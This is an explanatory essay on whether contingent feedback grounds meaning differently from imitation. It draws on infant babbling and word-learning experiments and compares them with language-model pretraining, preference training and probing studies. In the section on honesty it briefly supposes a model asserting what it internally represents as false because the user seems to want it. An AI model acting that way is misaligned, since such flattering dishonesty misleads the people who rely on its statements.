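# Does interactive feedback ground meaning in trained models differently from passive imitation?

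## What is the question, and what would answer it?

In 2003 the psychologist Michael Goldstein and two colleagues published an experiment on babbling with thirty mothers and their eight-month-old babies. For ten minutes in the middle of a play session, half of the mothers smiled at the baby, moved closer and touched it whenever it made a speech-like sound. The other half did the same things, but on cues from Goldstein that were unrelated to their own babies' sounds. The researchers told the mothers not to speak, so the babies had no words to copy. KSL reported at the time that the babies in the first group babbled more and their syllables came closer to mature speech, while the second group's babbling did not change.

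Contingent feedback is a response whose timing or content depends on what the learner has just done. The babies in the second group were yoked controls, learners who get the same responses but on another learner's schedule. Any baby might babble more when its mother smiles at it, but both groups got the same responses, so only the link between the baby's sound and the mother's reaction can explain the difference.

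Language models also learn in stages that differ in roughly this way. The first stage, imitation, produces a base model. A training program feeds the network an enormous amount of existing text, and at every point the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the model's prediction, but the text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

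The second stage starts from the base model. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates several answers to a prompt and people judge which are better. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the weights using pairs of answers already ranked. The term preference training covers both methods. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that imitation trains a model to reproduce one particular text token by token, whereas preference training works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid.

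Lambert illustrates the result with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through the second stage, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both answers contain the right name, so the question is whether the second stage changed what the model represents about the world or only how it uses those representations.

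The parallel with the babies is loose in two places. First, Goldstein measured the sound of babble and made clear that the study did not test whether the babies said words, so the result is about vocal form, not meaning. Second, preference training is only sometimes contingent. When a model trains on judgements of its own fresh outputs (on-policy training), the feedback depends on its behaviour, much as the mother's smile depended on the baby's. When it trains on a stored set of comparisons between answers that other models wrote, as is common with direct preference optimisation, it is closer to the yoked baby, because it receives real judgements of somebody else's behaviour. A clean test of contingency in language models would keep the amount and kind of judgement the same and vary only whose outputs the raters had judged.

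### Representation, grounding, honesty

A representation is an internal state that is about something. Carrying information is not enough to make something a representation, since smoke carries information about fire but does not represent anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe two further conditions common in philosophical theories: the system must use the state because of the information it carries, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

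Researchers who study the internals of language models usually start with a weaker test. They train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a sentence) and predicts some property, such as whether the sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) copied activations from a run on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into a run on a matching false one with Seattle in place of Paris, and checked whether the model's answer moved from false towards true. This is better evidence of a representation than a probe alone, but it leaves open what the internal state is about.

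Coelho Mollo and Millière count at least five meanings of "grounding" in this literature, and two of them matter here. Referential grounding is the relation that makes an internal state or a word about a particular thing or property in the world, as "Paris" is about the city. Communicative grounding is what speakers do to establish that they have understood each other, such as asking again, rephrasing and acknowledging. The two are connected because people can attach the same word to the world in different ways, and they find this out through conversation. But communicative grounding cannot supply reference by itself, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, because it only connects one speaker's representations to another's.

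The word "interactive" can blur the differences between communicative grounding, reference and understanding. A rater who clicks on the better of two answers does hardly any communicative grounding, because neither side can ask what the other meant. Whether the click helps connect the model's words to things in the world is a separate question, and so is whether the model understands them. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

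A model is truthful when what it says is true, and honest when it says what its internal states represent as true. A model that learned a popular misconception from its training text and repeats it is honest but untruthful. A model that asserts something its activations represent as false, because the user seems to want to hear it, is dishonest even if the statement happens to be true. Instructions often tell raters to reward "honesty", but raters see only the output, so they can reward at most truthfulness, and only when they know the answer.

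### Three hypotheses

One possibility is that preference training creates new representations of truth or reference. If so, a method that could not find them before training should find them afterwards. This is the boldest hypothesis and needs the most careful evidence. A probe can fail on a base model for other reasons, such as a prompt that did not make clear that the question was about truth. A new representation might also concern something else, such as whether to refuse a request. Stronger evidence would be an asymmetry between the base model and the later model. Du and colleagues found something like this when they copied activations between the two. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the later model, but those from the later model often failed in the base model. They conclude that further training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. Finding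 out whether something similar holds for truth itself would require a separate test.

A second possibility is that preference training leaves the model's representations unchanged but alters how they affect its output. If so, a probe that detects truth in the base model's representations should be about as accurate after training, even though the model's behaviour changes. The model's answers could match what it represents as true more often or less often, and the probe's results would be the same in either case. This is why honesty needs to be distinguished from truthfulness. The share of correct answers alone can't distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that has stopped reporting it.

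The third and most deflationary hypothesis is that preference training only changes the probabilities of things the base model could already say. A well-known precursor is the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after fine-tuning a model on just 1,000 selected examples. According to that hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability in the first stage of training, and the second stage teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a good enough prompt should produce most of the effect of preference training in the base model, with no further training.

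*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) offers some evidence of this kind. In its experiment, a 70-billion-parameter base model drafted most of each answer, while a smaller model that had been through the second stage occasionally supplied a few words. Most of these words came early in the answer. The paper's explanation is that a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", are enough to move a base model into the narrow range of continuations typical of a finished assistant. This fits the reweighting hypothesis well. But the experiment measured how widely the model's possible continuations spread, which is evidence about style, and a model can become more predictable in its phrasing without becoming more or less accurate.

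Lambert thinks, with good reason, that the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong as a general account. Training on a few thousand examples does change a model a great deal on tests that reward pleasant chat. But base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning learn to write long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as choosing a format. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that much of the difference between base models and their chat-tuned versions is in a narrow band of stylistic tokens, but doubts that this holds for reasoning. Lambert does keep a milder, related idea, the "elicitation" view, on which the second stage draws out potential already in the base model, but thinks even this is likely to hold only where the second stage is light.

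The reweighting hypothesis and the hypothesis that unchanged representations are put to new use both predict stable probe readings, but prompting can distinguish them. If a prompted base model behaves much like the trained one, reweighting is enough to explain the difference training made. If no prompt comes close and the probes still give the same readings, something between the representation and the output has changed. Finding a prompt that works settles the matter for that behaviour, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has tried the right prompt.

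The same hypothesis need not hold for every behaviour. Feedback could change tone through reweighting, while changing honesty through a new connection between old parts. The infant studies also allow more than one reading. Sturdy and Nicoladis (2017), in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, treat the 2003 result as plain reinforcement, in which a rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. That is close to reweighting. In a later experiment, *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), mothers also spoke, and the babies learned new sound patterns from speech that responded to their babbling but not from speech that came at unrelated moments. Reinforcement of existing sounds does not obviously explain that result.

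### A change that no probe would find

All three hypotheses assume that a change in what a model represents would show up somewhere inside it, but on one view of meaning it need not. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if some process of selection or learning kept the state because it carried that information. Fine-tuning that rewards factual accuracy could be such a process. Suppose a base model already has a state that tracks whether a city is in France, and fine-tuning leaves that state unchanged because it helps the model give answers that raters mark as correct. The state would then have gained a function, and with it a standard by which it can be wrong, even though none of the relevant weights changed.

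It follows that two networks with identical weights but different histories could differ in what their states are about, and no probe or prompt could tell them apart. Some people will reject the view for this reason, arguing that a difference in meaning doesn't matter if it changes nothing the system does. Others will reply that meaning simply works this way, just as the function of a heart depends on where hearts came from. Measurement will not settle this disagreement, so the question about reference is partly philosophical. It also follows that probe results that stay stable through training are evidence against the claim that training builds new representations, but not against the claim that it gives old ones a new meaning.

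### What "post-training" usually covers

The measurable part of the question has a practical difficulty that affects nearly all the evidence: the "Instruct" models that developers release have usually been through several post-training methods, combined in various orders. Post-training is everything that happens after the base model, and Lambert divides it into three methods. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which is still imitation because it is more next-token prediction, on chosen demonstrations. The second is preference training. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and not on anyone's opinion.

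A study that compares a base model with its Instruct version therefore measures the effect of the whole mixture. Du and colleagues partly address this by including models that had only supervised fine-tuning. But their supervised version of Llama 3.1 8B comes from the Tülu project, and Meta did not build its Instruct version from it, so differences between the two can't be attributed to preference training alone.

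Reinforcement learning is also becoming a larger part of training. By Lambert's figures, it took about 147,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made verifiable rewards popular, or roughly five per cent of the 2.8 million used in the first stage of training. Lambert expects the share to keep rising. If reinforcement learning left some representation unchanged in a small model that received little of it, that is weak evidence about a model that received far more.

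## What do infants learn from responses that depend on what they do?

A child learning to talk has to hear which differences between sounds matter in its language, produce those sounds, and connect words to things. Progress in one skill does not guarantee progress in the others, and researchers studying how adults' responses affect learning have mostly measured these skills one at a time. Their experiments also vary in how well they separate the effect of an adult's responses from the effect of the adult's presence alone.

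### Hearing a foreign sound

Young infants can tell apart the speech sounds of any language, but between six and twelve months they get much worse at distinctions that their own language does not use. *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a few hours of Mandarin could reverse this decline in American nine-month-olds, and whether the Mandarin had to come from a person in the room.

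The first experiment began with 32 babies from homes where people spoke only English. Half of them came to the laboratory for twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks with native Mandarin speakers. In each session, the speaker read to them from children's books for ten minutes and played with toys for fifteen. The other half had the same sessions in English. The babies sat on a blanket about three feet from the speaker, alone or in groups of two or three, and the speakers often looked them in the eye and used their names. Each baby in the Mandarin group heard about 33,000 Mandarin syllables over the five hours of sessions.

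The researchers then tested the babies on two Mandarin consonants that English lacks, roughly the ones that begin "qi" and "xi" in pinyin. They synthesised the two syllables to differ only in how long the opening hiss took to reach its loudest point, which was about 30 milliseconds in "qi" and about 100 in "xi". A loudspeaker repeated "xi", and on about half of the trials the sound changed to "qi" for six seconds. A baby who turned its head during the change saw a toy bear pound a drum or a toy monkey play the cymbals. On the other trials the sound stayed the same, and turning counted as a mistake. The score was the average of the percentage of changes on which the baby turned and the percentage of unchanged trials on which it didn't. A baby who always turned, or never did, would therefore score 50 per cent.

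The Mandarin group averaged 65.7 per cent, or about twenty right answers in thirty trials, and the English group averaged 56.7 per cent, or about seventeen. The two groups did equally well on the English sounds "ra" and "la", so the Mandarin group was not simply better at the game. The babies took the test between two and twelve days after their last session, and those who waited longer did not do significantly worse.

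Only 21 of the 32 babies finished the study, ten in the Mandarin group and eleven in the English group. The published standard errors give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about two to sixteen points for the nine-point difference. The babies very probably learned something from the Mandarin sessions, but how much is uncertain. Kuhl and colleagues also compare the American babies with babies of a similar age in Taiwan, who had heard Mandarin all their lives. The two groups' scores were not significantly different, but ten American babies are too few to show that five hours in a laboratory did as much as hearing Mandarin from birth.

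In the second experiment, another 32 babies heard Mandarin from DVDs. The same four speakers used the same books and toys, and the camera filmed them from a baby's position on the blanket, so that they seemed to be looking at the child. Half of the babies watched the films and half only heard the sound. Twenty-eight finished, and neither group did better on the test than the babies who had heard only English. A shortage of Mandarin can't be the reason, because the recordings contained nearly 50,000 syllables, and these babies heard the two test syllables about 3,500 times, compared with about 2,150 times in the live sessions.

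The live speakers in Kuhl and colleagues' experiment differed from the recordings in more than responsiveness, so the experiment doesn't show that babies learn speech sounds only from someone who responds to them. Kuhl and colleagues describe the comparison as "holding all other factors constant", but it was not yoked, and the live speakers were also physically present and held the babies' attention better. On a five-point scale, an observer rated attention at about 3.5 in the live sessions, 2.8 for the films and 1.5 for the sound alone. The babies with films paid more attention than the babies with sound alone but learned no more, which suggests that attention isn't the whole explanation. This is weak evidence, because the scale measured where the babies looked, and the babies with sound alone had almost nothing to look at.

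The live and recorded groups are also hard to compare, because Kuhl and colleagues assigned babies at random within each experiment but not between the two. The live experiment lost a third of its babies, while the recorded one lost an eighth. If the fussier babies dropped out of the live sessions, those who stayed may have been better learners from the start. That could inflate the gap between live and recorded Mandarin, but it could not easily explain the gap between live Mandarin and live English, since those two groups lost about the same number of babies.

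Neither experiment varied how often a speaker reacted to what a baby did. A yoked version would have put one baby on a live video link with the speaker and played a recording of that session to another baby, so that both saw the same person on the same screen. One of Kuhl and colleagues' suggestions about what a live person adds is that the babies followed the speakers' gaze to the toy or picture they were talking about, which may have helped the babies pick words out of the stream of speech and so notice the sounds in them. This would not require the speaker to respond to anything the baby did.

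### Changing babble with a smile

Goldstein's babbling experiment with Andrew King and Meredith West, published in 2003, is a better test of contingency because it had a yoked control. According to Sturdy and Nicoladis, each mother and baby had thirty minutes to get used to the playroom, ten minutes of ordinary play, ten minutes in which the mother followed her instructions, and ten minutes after the instructions ended. The ordinary play provided a baseline for each baby, and the final period let the researchers check whether any change lasted.

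The mothers' silence is the most informative feature of the design. Imitating a sound requires an example of it, which a smile doesn't provide. Whatever the babies needed in order to make a more mature syllable must therefore have come from the variety in their own babble or from speech they had heard before they came to the laboratory. The smile could influence only which they went on to make of the sounds they were already capable of making. A reward model's score for an answer has the same limitation. The score doesn't contain a better answer, so any improvement has to start from something the language model could already produce.

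Goldstein and his colleagues took the idea from birds. Young male songbirds learn mostly by copying older males, but female brown-headed cowbirds, which do not sing, also influence the young males' songs. Sturdy and Nicoladis describe how a female makes a small wing stroke after a song she prefers. When researchers later played songs to females, the songs that had drawn a wing stroke also drew more mating displays. A young male that repeats whatever draws a wing stroke will therefore learn a more effective song from the female's response.

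Reinforcement, the explanation that Sturdy and Nicoladis favour, accounts well for the amount of babbling. It accounts less well for the improvement in quality, because the mothers responded to speech-like sounds in general, which by itself gave the babies no reason to prefer the more mature ones. Perhaps the babies had already learned at home that more speech-like sounds got better responses, or the mothers smiled more warmly at those sounds without meaning to.

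Before any of this can happen, a baby has to learn that its sounds have effects. Goldstein's laboratory has since studied this in babies of three to five months, who are too young to produce mature syllables. According to The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning*, some babies played with a car that rolled forward and emitted a vowel sound when they babbled. Others played with a stranger who made a similar sound, touched the baby's shoulder and smiled. Both responded about as often as the baby's own caregiver would. A comparison group of "yoked" babies got the same responses at times unrelated to their babbling.

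After ten minutes the car or the stranger stopped responding for two minutes. Babies in all the groups became more vocal, but those who had played with the responsive car became the most vocal. Goldstein said they grabbed the car, moved it and "babbled like crazy at it". Psychologists call this an extinction burst, a temporary surge in a behaviour when its usual result stops coming. It is good evidence that the babies had come to expect a response, and it suggests that they can learn to expect one from an object as well as a person, which matters for explaining why contingency helps. According to Newswise's *babies learn power of voice through experimentation*, babies whose caregivers responded more to their sounds also had a stronger expectation that strangers would respond. This last finding is a correlation, and responsive caregivers may differ from others in many ways.

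In principle, a baby could have learned everything in these experiments from a recording except that babbling makes the car move. A recording could contain all the information about how "qi" differs from "xi", but the car in a recording would not move in response to the baby's babbling.

### Taking up patterns from speech

*Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* reports the later experiment, in which mothers did speak. Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade varied what the mothers said and when their nine-and-a-half-month-old babies heard it.

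*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* (Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe, 2022) summarises an experiment in which some mothers answered their babies' babbling with a resonant vowel, the full, open kind that adults use, and others answered with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Babies in a non-contingent condition heard the same kinds of speech, but at times unrelated to their babbling. Babies answered with vowels produced more resonant vowels, and babies answered with words produced more consonant-vowel syllables. Babies in the non-contingent condition adopted neither pattern.

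Neither reinforcement nor imitation can explain these results alone. The babies who heard vowels and the babies who heard words both got well-timed attention but changed in different ways, so attention alone wasn't enough. Hearing the speech wasn't enough either, because the babies in the non-contingent condition heard it and didn't change in the same way. The babies learned from the content of the speech, but only when it came in response to something they had done. In machine-learning terms, the mothers gave demonstrations in response to the learner's output. Supervised fine-tuning also provides demonstrations, but they don't normally depend on the model's output. In on-policy preference training, the model's output receives a judgement but no demonstration.

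Goldstein and Schwade report that the babies' new babble had the same form as their mothers' speech but not the same sounds. A baby whose mother said "doggy", for example, might produce more syllables like "ba" and "ma", which also pair a consonant with a vowel but use different consonants. Goldstein and Schwade conclude that the babies had found a general pattern in the speech and applied it to their own sounds, rather than simply copying what they heard.

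It is less clear whether the babies acquired anything new. Goldstein and Schwade write of "new vocal forms", while Terrace and colleagues think that the babies could probably make these sounds already and that the feedback raised how often they made them. Both can be right, since a baby might have occasionally combined a consonant and a vowel before doing so became an established part of its babbling. To settle the question, researchers would need a record of every sound each baby had made in the weeks before the experiment, and even that would leave out sounds the baby could have made but never did. The reweighting hypothesis raises the same disagreement about language models.

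### Connecting words to actions and objects

The babies in these experiments did not have to know what anything meant. In *Skype Me!* (2014), Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff tested word meaning with 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. I-LABS's *New research highlights importance of live interaction for children* explains that they taught the toddlers invented verbs, such as "blicking" and "frepping", so that no child could already know the words.

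The toddlers were split into three groups of twelve, at random according to a release from the Society for Research in Child Development (2013). One group met the experimenter in person, another met her over video chat, and the third, the yoked controls, watched a recording of her video chat with a different child. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* (Lovato and Waxman, 2016) reports that in person and over video chat, the experimenter first played with the child and used the child's name. She then taught four new verbs by performing each action and naming it in a full sentence, such as "I'm meeping this toy", where "meeping" meant an unfamiliar turning action.

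The recording controlled for much more than Kuhl's DVDs did. Toddlers who watched it saw the same person on a screen, teaching the same verbs in the same friendly manner and pausing for a child to answer. Unlike in video chat, her pauses, glances and replies fitted another child's behavior. Two explanations are still possible. Replies that fit what a child does may help the child learn, and replies that fit another child may be confusing or boring.

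For the test, each toddler sat in front of a split screen showing characters from *Sesame Beginnings*, a video series for very young children. A character on one side performed the action the child had learned, and a character on the other side performed a different action. A voice asked "Where is meeping? Can you find meeping?", and the researchers recorded where the child looked. The toddlers had to generalise from the experimenter to these characters. A child who had linked "meeping" only with the experimenter's face, or with the scene in which she said it, would have had no reason to look at one side more than the other.

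The toddlers who learned in person and those who learned over video chat both looked significantly longer at the matching action, but those who watched the recording did not. All the toddlers took the same kind of test, so if the matching clips had just been more fun to watch, the recording group should have preferred them too. Video chat worked about as well as meeting in person, which is strong evidence that the screen itself was not the obstacle. It is weaker evidence that the two are equally good, because with only twelve children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

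Roseberry's dissertation, *Blicking through video chats* (2011), used the same three conditions and also tracked the toddlers' eyes during the teaching. In the contingent conditions, toddlers' use of eye gaze predicted how well they learned the verbs. A responsive partner might make a child attend to her eyes, which then show the child which action she is naming. Or toddlers who are better at learning words may also be better at following people's eyes. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it assigned children to teaching conditions, not to ways of using eye gaze.

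Lovato and Waxman also review related experiments that did not teach words. Two-year-olds watched an experimenter hide a toy in a room and then had to find it. Children who were in the room when she hid it succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who watched on closed-circuit video. In a second experiment, all the children watched on video. The success rate was 65 per cent when the experimenter could see the children, played with them over the link for five minutes and kept interacting with them while she hid the toy. It was 35 per cent when the children first watched a recording of her playing with a previous participant.

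This result bears on the question of reference. The children who failed had presumably seen where the toy went, but they did not treat the picture on the screen as information about the room next door. A conversation with the person on the screen seems to have helped children make that connection, perhaps because it showed them that she was in the same world as they were and was talking about things in it.

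Two further experiments in the review involved no conversation. In one, children aged two and a half to three played a computer hide-and-seek game in which pressing the space bar revealed where stuffed animals were hiding in a real room. They found the animals as well as children who had watched the hiding through a one-way mirror, and better than children who had seen a recording of someone else playing the game.

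The other study used a tablet to teach two-year-olds the name of an unfamiliar object, a "toma", which they then had to pick out from four real objects. For some children, the video ran without stopping. For others, it paused until they touched the screen anywhere, and for a third group, it paused until they touched the box where the object was hidden. Children between 30 and 36 months learned the word in all three conditions, but children between 24 and 30 months learned it only when they had to touch the box.

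Lovato and Waxman conclude that young children learn better from screens when the contingency is specific. In the tablet experiment, though, touching the right box also made the child look where the object was about to appear, which may explain the benefit. The older children learned without the contingency, so it is not always necessary. The age difference suggests that some dependence on the child's own action helps most when a child is least able to work out alone what a word refers to.

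### Which results bear on reference?

A baby can hear the difference between "qi" and "xi" without knowing what either means, and Kuhl's experiments did not test whether the babies knew any meanings. Hearing the difference is knowledge about sounds, though it helps with learning Mandarin words later, because a child who cannot hear it will confuse words that differ only in that sound. Babble also lacks meaning, even when a baby learns to say "ba" more clearly, because the baby is not saying it about anything and nothing in the world could make it the wrong thing to say.

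"Meeping", by contrast, stands for one kind of action and not another, so a toddler who looks at the wrong side of the screen has mistaken its meaning. Of the outcomes these researchers measured, only this one and the "toma" result bear directly on reference. The evidence for the "meeping" result is limited, because *Skype Me!* used four verbs and had twelve toddlers in each condition, including the yoked condition, which matters most for contingency.

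The toddlers were also about two years old, and they already knew many words and understood that people use words to talk about things. A responsive partner helped them add a few verbs to a language that was already connected to the world. This leaves open how that connection first formed and whether it required responses. It also leaves open whether contingency is part of what makes a word refer, or only makes it easier for a child to notice which action the speaker has in mind. If it only makes the action easier to notice, a responsive adult helps a child learn "meeping" in the same way that a quiet room would.

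## Is responsive feedback necessary, and why does it help?

Two-year-olds can learn what a word means without anyone responding to what they are doing. Younger children probably can too, though the evidence for them is thinner. These experiments can still be read as showing that responses make learning easier, and that a child who gets few of them finds another way to learn.

### Learning from other people's conversations

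In 2001 Nameera Akhtar and two colleagues let toddlers watch one adult teach another a new word. *Analyzing the effect of sibling number on input and output* summarises this experiment and later ones. Two-and-a-half-year-olds learned names for both objects and actions, while children of about two learned only the object names. Two-year-olds could learn an object's name even when they were busy with something else and the speaker did not stress the word. Other researchers have found some learning from overheard speech at 16 months. Even at nine months, according to *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding*, infants take in an object in much the same way whether they watch two people attend to it together or share in the attention themselves.

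Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) point out in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* that laboratory experiments make it easy for children to learn from overheard speech. In most of these experiments, the child had one word to learn, and the speaker repeated it, stressed it and looked or pointed at the object. Little else competed for the child's attention. Foushee and Srinivasan add that no study had found that children who could overhear more speech at home went on to learn more words, although studies had found this for speech addressed to the child. A later review, *Beyond adult speech*, cites an exception in which speech that children overheard from other children predicted their own speech better than speech addressed to them did.

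In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) separated responsiveness from physical presence. They taught the word "modi" to 176 toddlers, half about 24 months old and half about 30. The speaker put one unfamiliar object into an opaque bucket and another into a clear bin, then looked into the bucket and said "I see a modi!" Only the wrong object was visible, so a child who linked the word to what they could see would make a mistake. Some children met the speaker in person and others saw her on a screen. She either used the child's name and paused when the child's attention wandered, or followed a script regardless of what the child did.

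A second researcher, who did not know which object was the modi, then asked each child for it four times, so guessing would average two right answers. When the speaker had been in the room and responsive, both age groups did better than chance. When she had been in the room but unresponsive, the 30-month-olds still averaged nearly three out of four, but the 24-month-olds did no better than guessing. When she had been on a screen, neither group reliably learned the word, whether she responded or not.

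Responsiveness was therefore unnecessary for the older toddlers in person, and on a screen it was not enough for either age group. Whether the younger toddlers needed it in person was not established. Above-chance scores in one condition but not the other would not show that the conditions differed, and a direct comparison at 24 months found no significant effect of responsiveness.

The result on the screen seems to conflict with *Skype Me!*, in which toddlers learned verbs over video chat. But Roseberry's toddlers heard each verb twelve times, compared with four times for "modi", and they took the test on a screen, so they never had to apply a word learned from an image to a real object. Her experimenter also played with each child first. Troseth and her colleagues collected their data before video chat was common, from children who had mostly seen people on television, where nobody talks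 to viewers about the viewers' own surroundings. In an earlier experiment with the same task, more children learned the word from video when a parent pointed out that the objects on the screen were the same as those in the room. Those children had lacked a reason to think that the word applied to things around them, and a parent could supply it without anyone on the screen responding to the child.

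### Communities where adults rarely talk to babies

Tseltal Maya mothers in southern Mexico carry their babies on their backs for most of the day and seldom talk to them. *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village* (Casillas, Brown and Levinson, 2020) analysed daylong recordings of ten children aged up to three. In randomly chosen clips, people spoke to the child for an average of 3.6 minutes an hour and to somebody else within earshot for 21 minutes. Estimates of child-directed speech in the United States and Canada are at least three times higher. Rates are similar to the Tseltal figure in at least two other small-scale societies. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* gives 3.9 minutes an hour for Shipibo-Konibo children and cites 3.1 for children learning Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea.

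The Tseltal children nevertheless babbled, said their first words and began combining words at about the ages typical of Western children. All five children aged 14 months or more were combining words. The recordings covered only ten children, each of a different age, so they could reveal a long delay but not a delay of a month or two. They also don't show how many words each child knew, the outcome on which directed speech has its best-documented effect.

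Among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues (2017) estimated from regular observations that people spent less than a minute per daylight hour talking one-to-one to children under four. Medical Xpress' *Researchers study the universality of language acquisition in children* (2017) adds that these children have eight people around them on average, so they can overhear plenty of speech. Estimates from recordings run as high as 4.8 minutes an hour. In *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, Scaff, Casillas and colleagues found that the figures depend heavily on whether researchers count background and overlapping voices. Hearing so little directed speech may also weaken phonological processing. In *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing*, Tsimane children and adults repeated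 invented words less accurately than people in earlier studies elsewhere, though those studies differed in many other ways.

Foushee and Srinivasan looked for Tseltal words that a baby could have learned only by overhearing. Tseltal adults greet one another with terms that depend on sex and age, but they have no such greeting for infants. The researchers seated 21 infants, aged 5 to 15 months, on their mothers' laps in front of two faces, such as an old woman's and a young man's. Each mother kept her eyes closed and repeated a greeting she heard over headphones. The infants then looked more at the person the greeting suited.

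This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the paper's title implies. Only 15 infants gave enough data for the comparison that corrects for liking one face more. Eleven of them had results in the expected direction, but the average effect was not statistically significant in the main tests. The analysis that did give a clear result treats successive 20-millisecond slices of the same look as separate observations, which exaggerates its certainty. The evidence for common nouns was stronger, with 17 of 21 infants having results in the expected direction, but the infants could have learned those words from the few minutes an hour when people spoke to them.

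Even if the greeting result holds, it doesn't show that a child could learn with no responses. Casillas and colleagues describe Tseltal exchanges with small children as brief and often wordless, such as passing an object back and forth. In the most interactive minutes of the day, speech to the child rose to a rate of 13 minutes an hour. An audio recorder also misses silent responses, such as a mother shifting the baby on her back when it fusses, and Goldstein's babbling experiment showed that a mother's silent response can be enough to change babble. So children don't need frequent spoken replies, but they may still need some kind of response.

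### A learner that nobody answers

A machine can learn to connect speech with images without anyone responding to it. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with transcripts of the speech he heard. One part of the network converted each video frame into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike otherwise. The network took no actions, and no person gave it feedback on whether it had understood a word.

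Given a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's videos, the network picked the right frame 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the researchers shuffled which utterances went with which frames before training, the score fell to about chance. On photographs of objects against plain backgrounds, which looked quite unlike the videos, it scored 35 per cent. A learner can therefore link some words to kinds of object from their co-occurrence alone.

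But the child in the recording had turned his head towards whatever interested him, and adults often talk about what a child is looking at. Like a yoked baby, the network received speech that fitted another learner's behaviour. It could still benefit, because when an adult names what the child is looking at, the word matches the video frame. Training the same network on footage in which the adults talked only to each other could show how much this helped.

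### What a response might add

A responsive partner may help simply by keeping a child alert and interested. *Learning from others is good, with others is better* explains that, on this account, interaction isn't special in itself, and social situations are just more arousing and memorable. Looking time gives this account little support. In *Let's Chat*, the share of the demonstration that a child watched did not predict whether the child learned the word. *Influence of behavioural contingency on developmental song learning in young zebra finches* (2026) reports a similar result in birds. Young finches spent more time near a robot bird that answered their calls than near one that did not, but they did not copy its song significantly better.

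A child can also watch closely but look at the wrong thing. A parent who waits until a child is looking at a cup and then says "cup" rules out most of the things the word could mean. If this is why contingency helps, the response matters only for its timing, and a recording that happened to match the child's gaze would work as well. This explanation fits both the success of Vong's network and the benefit the younger two-year-olds got from touching the right box in the "toma" experiment.

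Babies may also learn from responses which things can refer to other things. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* describes an experiment by John Watson in which two-month-olds could move a toy above the crib by moving their heads. They moved their heads more and cooed and smiled at the toy, while yoked babies, whose toy moved regardless of what they did, did not. In later experiments, a robot without a human-like face reacted to infants' sounds and movements, and the infants then treated its turns towards objects as if it were showing them something.

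Luchkina and Xu (2023), in *Social Contingency Facilitates Infants' Vocabulary Growth Above and Beyond Language Input*, hypothesise that at around 12 to 14 months, infants come to understand that words refer to things through a history of contingent exchanges. The evidence from Tseltal infants is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis unless wordless exchanges are enough, and nobody has yet counted those exchanges.

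### Contingency without a person

In *Did I just do that?*, Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021) tested responsive feedback without a social partner. They built a tablet app that drew a moving coloured shape within 160 milliseconds of a baby's voice. Thirty babies aged about six and a half months used the app for five minutes, and thirty yoked babies watched the shapes that another baby's voice had produced. Both groups made about the same number of sounds, after allowing for how vocal each baby was beforehand. But in the responsive group, 64 per cent of the sounds came in the second half of the session, compared with 48 per cent in the yoked group.

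The researchers chose this second comparison after looking at the data from ten of the babies, but leaving those babies out gave the same result. Since the totals were similar, some of the rise may reflect a quiet start, perhaps because the babies were busy watching the shapes. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise within three minutes when a plush monkey repeated babies' own sounds. This evidence is weaker because the study had no yoked group and the rise was no longer significant without the first 15 seconds.

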